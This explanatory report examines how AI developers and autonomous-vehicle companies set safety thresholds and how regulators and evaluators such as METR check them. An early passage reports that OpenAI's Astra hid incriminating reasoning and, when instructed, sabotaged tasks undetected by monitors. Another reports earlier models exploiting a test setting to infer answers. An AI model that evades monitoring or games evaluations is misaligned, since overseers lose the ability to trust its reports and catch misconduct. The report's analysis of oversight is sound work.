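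The designation also tested the stopping rule. In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and would halt development until it had specified a Critical standard for safeguards. In mid-August 2026 OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new controls, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused.

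OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that it judged the safeguards sufficient. It could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical while it was building the required safeguards, but the public never saw a period in which Astra was officially Critical and held back because safeguards were missing.

The system card describes three safeguards against unauthorised action by the model itself: compulsory alignment tests before internal use, an initial period of restricted internal deployment, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions after release. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

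OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to write incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could perform some sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. They still weaken confidence in monitoring, a safeguard on which the release partly depended, and a Critical standard should state how often a monitor may miss such behaviour.

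### How the measurements fail

A test saturates when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. It can still confirm that a model has passed one capability level, but not show whether the model is approaching the next. OpenAI has retired the two tests it had used to assess High cyber capability because they were saturated, and it is considering retiring two of the four High biological tests. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort. With four tries at each problem, it also solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering problems that OpenAI had only just added.

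Leaked answers can make a test score overstate a model's ability. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built the version with recent flaws. It also retired a protein test after finding that some earlier versions of the model had worked out from the phrase "single_true" in one of the test's settings that each question had only one right answer.

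Scores can also understate what a model can do, either because testers did not draw out all its abilities or because the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound, so a model that scores just below a threshold may actually exceed it.

Some tests measure a substitute that may not track the real danger. Another retired biological test asked a model to design DNA sequences and scored them with prediction software. A better score could have meant that the model understood biology better, or that it had learned to produce sequences the software rated highly. Three of the four current Critical tests avoid this problem by using unpublished laboratory results, but predicting an experiment is still different from creating a pathogen.

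The choice of scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. If a policy set its threshold at 40 hours, about one working week, the model would be under it by the first figure and over it by the other two.

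The hands-on laboratory test has the same weakness, since whether Astra clears the 80% threshold depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. On ten long hacking scenarios, Irregular found that Astra solved nine at least once, though its average success rate was 59%. The number solved at least once is more relevant if an attacker can retry freely, and the average is more relevant if one failed attempt would alert the defenders. A developer should choose the scoring rule based on the threat it is worried about, before running the test.

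### Precaution or numerical limits

When tests are this uncertain, developers can treat a model as dangerous until they can show otherwise. OpenAI did this when it planned for each new model as though it might reach High cyber capability, and again with Astra in August. Safeguards take time to build, and the preliminary finding gave the company 25 days to work on them before the formal designation.

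The main reason to prefer a precautionary rule is that it corrects the incentive to test poorly that ordinary thresholds create. Under a precautionary rule, a developer must protect any model whose danger it cannot rule out. Poor testing therefore leads to stricter limits, and a company that wants lighter ones has a reason to test well.

The approach has drawbacks, which in Astra's case included paused research, extra computing and refusals of legitimate security work. "Cannot rule out" is also open to interpretation, since an optimistic team may feel sure after ten failed attempts when a determined sceptic would rule out almost nothing. Once a developer treats every new model as High, that level no longer distinguishes between models. Only the next threshold up can change a decision, so it needs the best tests.

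A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. The alternative is a risk threshold, a numerical limit on how much harm the model's release would add. That harm also depends on who would use the model and how well the safeguards work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. Releasing it would add 0.2 expected attacks a year, or one every five years. A safeguard that reliably stopped nine in ten groups from getting the model's help would reduce that to one every 50 years.

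Such a limit would make AI releases more like SFCTA's scheme for vehicles, in which a company knows the maximum permitted crash rate in advance. It would also let a regulator compare developers and weigh dangers against benefits. Google DeepMind's phrase about additional expected harm is already a step toward such a limit, but the level doesn't include a figure. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, risk tiers should be "measurable" and developers may include risk estimates in them.

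But nobody knows the inputs. A car company can count collisions, while the number of groups seeking a weapon is largely secret and their chances of success are guesswork. If two inputs could each be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be wrong by a factor of 100. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on similar grounds. In a passage that METR quotes, it says they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of these risks is still developing.

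Numbers are more practical for safeguards, because a developer can test those repeatedly without harming anyone. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 policy as not much of a commitment, because the policy's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. A developer that publishes a pass mark, such as a minimum refusal rate, should also state the number and kind of attempts and the confidence required.

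Vague evidence of danger should be enough to tighten the limits on a model, but to loosen them again, the developer should have to meet a figure that it published before the tests began. For example, if the developer required a success rate of at most 1% for a given type of attack, at 95% confidence, it would need 299 attempts without a success. If any attempt succeeded, it would have to run a larger test or improve the safeguard.

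## Who checks a vehicle developer's claims

A published pass mark protects the public only if someone can tell whether the developer has met it. In the United States, most of the evidence about driverless vehicles comes from the company that wants to expand. California's regulators can refuse a permit after reading that evidence, while federal regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong.

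### Six kinds of check

The table runs roughly from the weakest arrangement to the strongest and describes how each usually works.

| Arrangement | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own statement | Whatever the company publishes | The company | Nobody |
| Self-certification to a regulator | A signed declaration, sometimes with records | The company | The regulator, if the form is incomplete or proves false |
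| Regulator's review of a safety case | The argument, and as much evidence as the rules require | Taxpayers, with a fee from the company | The regulator |
| Audit that the company commissions | Internal documents and staff, within an agreed scope | The company | The auditor can withhold a certificate but cannot stop the cars |
| Approval before use | Documents, test results and the maker's safety management | Usually the applicant, at least in part | The approval authority |
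| Independent study of outcomes | Crash records and mileage | The researchers' funders | Nobody |

The order is only rough, because a checker with good evidence does not always have the power to refuse permission. A hired auditor may read more internal documents than a regulator does, but cannot keep a car off the road. An independent study measures actual harm but comes late. The IIHS study of Waymo, for example, appeared in 2026 but covered driving only through 2024. Regulators therefore need the power to refuse permission before a release, and outside researchers need the data to check its results.

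### What California checks before it issues a permit

California combines self-certification with a review by its DMV. In an application to deploy, the company certifies that it has driven the required test miles and uploads the totals on a DMV template. It also certifies that:

- the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain
- the driving system is designed to obey traffic law, except where safety requires otherwise
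- the vehicles meet current industry standards for resisting cyberattacks
- the company has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe on public roads

The California DMV requires whoever completes a plan or report to sign it under penalty of perjury. This deters lying, but it isn't perjury for an engineer to sincerely overrate a car.

The DMV looks more closely at the safety case, though it may not see the whole case. The company must submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, supported by a description of the evidence. The company could report that the car passed thousands of simulated pedestrian crossings and leave out the early failures that led engineers to change the simulation. The DMV may ask for more information or consult outside experts, but it does not have to do either. The rules do not specify what an expert would see or whether the DMV would publish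 the expert's advice.

The DMV uses what the company submits to judge whether the risk is unreasonable, and the rules do not provide for the department to run its own driving test. The DMV has 30 business days to say whether an application is complete, and 30 more to point out deficiencies. If it refuses a permit, the company can demand a hearing before the department's director or one of its own officers.

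The DMV could verify more with the powers it already has. For example, it could pick hard-braking reports at random and ask for the video of each. If the company had misdescribed 5% of a large set of reports, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of those about 95% of the time. To find events that the company had left out, the DMV would have to sample driving logs instead.

### What California learns after approval

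The state gets better evidence once the cars are in service. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. Unless the notice follows a traffic stop, the officer also sends the DMV a copy, so the department can tell when a company has failed to forward a notice.

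The DMV can also demand video, the software version and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash. It can question a company based on a credible report from a city or a member of the public, and a company that doesn't answer can lose its permit.

In November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering active construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). A review of documents is unlikely to reveal a fault like that, so California's stronger checks after approval make sense, but they catch the fault only after the public has been exposed to it.

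### Federal rules on vehicles and crashes

Federal regulation also lets manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate later. Zoox certified its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The agency said it was closing the case when it gave Zoox an early exemption, on condition that the company "remove or cover" statements claiming compliance, according to The American Bazaar.

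Zoox later needed a second federal exemption before it could start commercial service. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to the Federal Register (2026), and Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026) says Zoox must keep reporting data. A robotaxi with ordinary controls can avoid this approval step because the federal government has set no minimum safety standard for driving software.

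NHTSA requires companies to report crashes. The current version of its order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged during the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report some crashes sooner and the rest by the fifteenth of the following month, as Mondaq explains.

These reports made the IIHS study possible, but they omit much of what a regulator needs. SFCTA points out that companies do not have to report miles driven, traffic violations, unplanned stops or obstruction of emergency crews. NHTSA withholds some details from the public, including exact locations, and warns that several companies may report the same crash with different values. Consumer Reports (2025) criticised the amended order for dropping some earlier requirements and doing little about companies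 that underreport.

Even an accurate crash count can mislead when the mileage is missing. By 19 November 2026, California's public dashboard listed 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles that year, 536 of them involving Waymo. Waymo's fleet may also have driven most of the miles. If it drove 97% of them, its crash rate would be less than half that of the other companies combined. If it drove 90%, its rate would be about 65% higher than theirs. Both shares are hypothetical, and readers can't tell from the crash count alone which is closer to the truth.

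In 2025 NHTSA planned to replace the order with a permanent rule and to consider requiring operators to report their fleet sizes and miles travelled. It should require both, because operators already need to know these figures.

Other federal plans are mixed. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles and making more information public, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The next month, in a letter quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems, national data-sharing and a voluntary pilot programme that could override state law. If that programme began before a federal driving standard existed, a company might avoid California's review without facing an equivalent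 one.

### The promised federal driving standard

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA said it was "accelerating" the first performance standards for automated vehicles. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, describes a three-year, $5 million consortium with a branch of SAE that will gather experts and data. The US Department of Transportation repeated the promise on 3 September in its national strategy, announced in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

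The rule was at a much earlier stage than the announcements might suggest. The Office of Management and Budget listed it as "prerule", with no legal deadline and an advance notice due in October 2026. An advance notice asks for comments before the agency proposes any requirements. On 19 November, Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) described NHTSA's October proposals on tyres and on lights for automated vehicles, but mentioned no notice on driving performance. The article also listed a workshop on 1 and 2 December about exemptions, guidance and changes to existing standards. The notice had probably been delayed, though a law-firm round-up could have missed it.

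According to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A three-year consortium funded in July 2026 would run until about mid-2029. NHTSA could use early results, but the schedule leaves little room for delay.

NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies", or things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and attach a test to each. The tests must be objective, practicable and repeatable. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. Such a standard would be a big improvement even if manufacturers still certified their own vehicles, because NHTSA could repeat a test and catch a false claim.

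However, a repeatable test can encourage a company to prepare for the test rather than for the street. An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that the standard should also cover exceptional situations, such as an officer waving traffic through against the signal. It proposes requiring manufacturers to identify such situations and demonstrate what the car does when its confidence drops. It also calls for limits on what remote staff can authorise and a log of what they do.

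NHTSA could reconcile the two aims by publishing a range of conditions and drawing the details of each test at random. The company would know that its car must respond to a police officer's signals, but not where the officer would stand or how bright the light would be. The agency would still have to show that these tests were objective enough under US vehicle safety law.

### Approval before use in Britain

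Britain has chosen to approve driverless vehicles before companies use them. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 should take full effect in late 2027. Until then, a pilot scheme allows operation on public roads without a safety driver for the first time, as Gardner (2026) explains for the law firm Shoosmiths. Applications were due to open in spring 2026, and a company that wants to carry passengers must complete several steps:

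1. The authorities assess the vehicle and list it as self-driving. The applicant must show that the system can perform the whole driving task safely and lawfully within its design limits, without human oversight.
2. If the vehicle cannot comply with existing construction rules, such as those that assume a driver, the operator obtains a special order that exempts it from them.
3. The operator registers the vehicle as self-driving, which ties responsibility for it to a legal entity.
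4. The operator obtains a passenger permit under Part 5 of the 2024 Act, which covers services resembling taxis, private hire cars and buses.

The applicant must also show how it detects and investigates incidents and works with emergency crews. Once the cars are running, it must keep its safety reports up to date and notify the authorities immediately of safety incidents. Trials with a safety driver continue under a separate code of practice, so companies can gather evidence before they apply to the pilot.

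The assessment uses the latest draft of a United Nations regulation on automated driving, which sets minimum technical requirements. The UN approach also includes an audit of the maker's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and learning from incidents. An audit might reveal that no one is responsible for checking a software update before it reaches the whole fleet. Because an audit cannot show that the car will stop for a child, the authority also needs vehicle tests and reports from the road.

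Where vehicles need approval before use, the company must persuade a regulator that can refuse. Britain and California both require such approval, but Britain assesses the vehicle against a detailed technical regulation, while a Californian applicant supports its own safety case by citing "relevant standards and best practices". The British approach should make decisions more consistent, provided the authority has enough skilled staff to question applicants' claims.

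The main drawback is delay. Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles by June 2026, while Britain was only starting its first pilot without safety drivers. Approval also comes before most of the road evidence exists, so it makes sense for the government to use lessons from the pilot to shape the permanent scheme, as Gardner notes it will.

### Audits that developers commission

Waymo and other developers may also hire their own auditors to reassure regulators and the public. An auditor can interview staff, read confidential procedures and check whether employees follow them, which can be more thorough than a regulator's review of a written summary. But the company chooses the auditor, the scope of the audit and usually how much of the result to publish.

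The scope of an audit matters most. Suppose a robotaxi company commissions an audit of how its remote staff help stuck cars. The auditor could check training records, staffing levels and the reliability of the communication link. A good result would be useful evidence about remote assistance, but not about how well the car detects cyclists. It would show that the staff could cope with a citywide power cut only if the auditor had tested that scenario. If the company issued a press release calling its safety "independently audited", it would be claiming far more than the auditor had examined.

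An audit is more useful to outsiders if the company publishes the scope, exclusions and unresolved findings, and lets the auditor choose which records to inspect. A regulator that relies on an audit should receive the full report directly from the auditor. It should also approve the auditor, since an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

### The dispute over disclosure

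Outside checks depend on data that companies often prefer to keep private. Since January 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission has required robotaxi companies to report their mileage, collisions, complaints, citations and stoppages in more detail. The first public reports were heavily redacted because the companies had asked for confidential treatment. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority found that the commission had not ruled on such requests and still listed some as "under review" after more than three years.

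The DMV's figures covered test driving, but until the 2026 rules a company with a deployment permit did not have to report its miles. The published total fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo had moved more of its driving from testing to deployment. A reader could have concluded from that total that driverless cars were disappearing, although robotaxi trips in San Francisco were growing quickly. In 2025 Waymo also stopped publishing its local trip numbers. SFCTA had to invent Omicron for its simulation because data from real companies was inadequate.

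The companies' requests for confidentiality are not public, so outsiders cannot assess the arguments in them. There are some plausible and strong reasons for secrecy, though. A record of where and when each trip began and ended could reveal where a passenger lives or which clinic they visited. It could also show competitors which districts are worth serving. Crash videos may include bystanders who never agreed to appear in them.

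Cities reply that they cannot judge the effects on their streets without data. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says the lack of public data makes it "unfeasible" for city officials to assess safety and operations objectively. Todd Spencer, president of the truckers' association OOIDA, accuses the industry of fighting "even minimal transparency and accountability". Spencer has an interest in the argument because his members may lose work to driverless trucks, but the redactions give his complaint some support.

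The privacy argument is much weaker for totals than for individual trips. A company's monthly mileage in San Francisco does not identify any passenger. A competitor might learn something from it about the size of the business, but Waymo already publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate its crash rates. Waymo does this voluntarily and could stop, as it did with its local trip figures.

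The quarterly mileage reports in California's 2026 rules close part of the gap. Companies must also send the DMV their full federal crash reports, and this duty will continue even if NHTSA rescinds its crash-reporting order. The DMV can therefore calculate crash rates itself, but its deployment rules do not require it to publish the mileage or break it down by city.

A fair compromise would be to publish monthly figures for each company in each city, covering miles driven, crashes, long stops and the number of times its vehicles blocked emergency crews. The regulator could limit access to trip records to its own staff and researchers who agree to protect them. It should also set a deadline of a few months for ruling on confidentiality requests, because a three-year review can outlast the service the data describe. Cruise, for example, lost its driverless permits less than two years after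 it first received permission to charge fares.

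## Who checks an AI developer's claims

An AI developer in the United States does not need a permit to release a model, so outsiders can check its claims only as far as the developer allows or the law requires.

### What a checker has to establish

A developer that releases a model under a published policy makes four claims, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

| Claim | How it can be false | Access needed to check it |
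|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the right model | It tested an earlier version, or changed the model's tools afterwards | Version records and the final model |
| The tests drew out the model's full abilities | The model refused, recognised the test or had poor tools | The model without safeguards, its raw chain of thought and plenty of computing power |
| The safeguards work | They stop the testers' attacks but not a determined attacker's | The version that users will get, details of its filters and records of misuse |
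| The decision followed the policy | Managers discounted a bad result or changed a rule after seeing it | Dated test records, internal documents and staff interviews |

A checker needs access to the model both with and without its safeguards. Someone who tests only the public version may not be able to tell whether the model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. Refusals made Astra's result on OpenAI's hands-on laboratory test uncertain in this way. Someone who tests only the version without safeguards learns nothing about how well the safeguards work.

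Checking whether the developer followed its policy requires evidence from inside the company. If managers lowered a pass mark just before a release, testing the model would not reveal it, but dated records or an employee might. Employees may speak more freely without a manager in the room. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

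### Reports that developers write themselves

Most public information about a new model's safety comes from its system card. The developer knows more about the model than any outsider, so a candid system card can be very informative. But the developer also chooses the tests and decides how to describe the results.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

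In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but omitted how close Anthropic was to a factor of two, the figure in its threshold for AI research.

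### Government institutes and private evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models. They do not need developers' money, and they can consult government specialists in weapons and intelligence. But they work by agreement with developers and cannot block a release. A developer can therefore influence how early they get a model, which version they get and how long they have to test it.

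Private evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free access and tokens, the units in which they measure model use (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

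Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More internal information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact some information |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has first-tier access and is using it to review what Anthropic wrote in August about chemical and biological weapons. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In the upper two tiers, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

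"Independent evaluation" can therefore mean different things. A first-tier evaluator may do excellent work, but the public sees it only if Anthropic agrees. A developer that cites an outside evaluation should state who could have stopped the results from being published.

### METR's two arrangements with Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic under two arrangements in autumn 2026. Under the first, from 12 August to 29 October, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The second, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

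Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, but under the second arrangement it can redact only narrowly defined categories of information and cannot veto METR's findings.

The study used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's own list, quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shows how much else they could examine:

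- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- data on training compute and the efficiency of training methods
- staff numbers and the amount of code written
- spending on AI agents
- internal surveys and documents on how far AI could do research alone

Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could therefore assess Anthropic's measurements in detail, but it did not independently test whether Anthropic had drawn out those models' full abilities.

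### How METR estimated the speed of progress

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR attributed its higher figure to data from newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Someone who studied only public releases would not have seen the data from these newer models.

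The confidence interval covers error in each model's score but not uncertainty from the choice of models or method. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

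Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR was very uncertain but attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

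Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence about the company as a whole. The employees' estimate could be roughly right even if the company's overall speedup is much smaller. If half the time on a project goes to waiting for training runs, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

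The evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure. The benchmarks measure performance on tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to deciding which experiments are worth running.

### Who controlled what the public saw

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state which conclusions depended on redacted material but could not show readers that material.

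Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Helping others go faster is a reasonable concern if faster progress is itself the danger. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

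The same day, METR also published a review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also thought the public report understated the acceleration overall.

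METR's "twice as fast" figure uses a later baseline than the one in Anthropic's threshold for AI research, so it does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold. If AI caused only 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the baseline pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless took the report and Anthropic's policy to indicate that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic promised to publish its own assessment within weeks.

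Despite these limits, METR's review was valuable. METR examined both whether Anthropic might have reached a threshold and whether the company had followed its procedures, and published a finding less reassuring than Anthropic's own report.

### Whether OpenAI has matched these terms

OpenAI has promised an approach similar to Anthropic's, according to UA.News. Its pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, was much narrower. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and kept the devices they used in the building.

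The terms of five METR projects show how much control a developer can keep:

| Project | What evaluators could examine | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, from February 2026 | Top internal models, raw chains of thought and non-public information | Approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but could not edit the report |
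| Pilot inside OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some staff | Evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not independently disclose its redactions |
| Review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Extensive records and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
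| Employee-like access at Anthropic, from October | Most internal systems used to assess risk | Can redact narrow categories but cannot veto findings |

The right to disclose redactions is important because without it, a reader cannot tell whether a summary omits the main finding. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI's pilot terms differed from those Anthropic announced in October.

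A developer may also choose not to use its powers over an evaluator's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that its review changed none of their conclusions. But a developer's right to veto can still make evaluators more cautious about what they write.

### What the law requires

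Laws can require some checks, but most of the relevant US state rules have the developer write the policy that the state then enforces.

| Rule | Timing | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether a developer follows its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Mainly whether a developer follows its own framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Probably the same, depending on the scope of the audit |
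| California, SB 813, as introduced | Still a bill at the end of 2025 | Whether a developer meets a private certifier's standards |
| California, AB 1405, as introduced | Still a bill at the end of 2025 | The auditors, not the models |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | The developer's framework, and the model itself if the Commission chooses |

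California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

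Turning a published promise into a legal duty gives a developer a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called this framework weaker than the main policy and said it contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic could break a promise in its main policy without violating the framework it wrote for the law.

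The legislature's 2025 version of New York's law would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let the state dispute a developer's judgement of the danger. The amended law is closer to California's, though it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The Illinois audits could catch a developer that skipped a promised test or ignored its result. But if they check only whether the developer followed its own framework, a company that set its threshold far too high could still pass. A useful audit would also assess the quality of the tests, which would require access to the model as well as the documents.

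As first written, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. A certifier could set its own threshold and test models against it, but certifiers might compete for business by making their standards easier to meet. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. That could help expose bad auditors, but it would not set a standard for what counts as a safe model.

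The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Signatories define their own risk tiers and must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. For the most capable models, they normally also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

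Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and test models itself or through experts it appoints. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those the state laws give their regulators. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so it may find a problem only after people are using the model.

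### The executive order and the White House accord

The June 2026 executive order invited developers to submit new models for government review before release, but they can refuse. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 shows that a company may cooperate anyway, especially since the government used export controls against Anthropic the same month. But such pressure can't replace a published test, because the government can ask more of one developer than another.

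Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Anthropic says the accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

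The accord has no legal force. A company that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise, but the accord would give the government no power to fine it or stop a release. The accord may still help by making outside review normal across the industry. Its value depends on the terms each company agrees with its evaluators, which can range from access similar to an employee's to a short visit with no right to publish.

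### Objections to outside evaluators

One objection is that evaluators can become too close to the companies they check, a problem known as capture. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of the Anthropic study had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

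Disclosure helps, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is evidence that METR has kept some independence. But it would be safer if developers could not end an evaluator's access in response to criticism. A regulator could approve a pool of evaluators, assign one to each developer for a fixed period, and limit job moves between evaluators and developers. Bank regulators offer a partial precedent, since they place permanent examiners inside the largest banks.

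That comparison also shows a shortage of expertise. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Six researchers with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and may spend most of their time keeping up with them.

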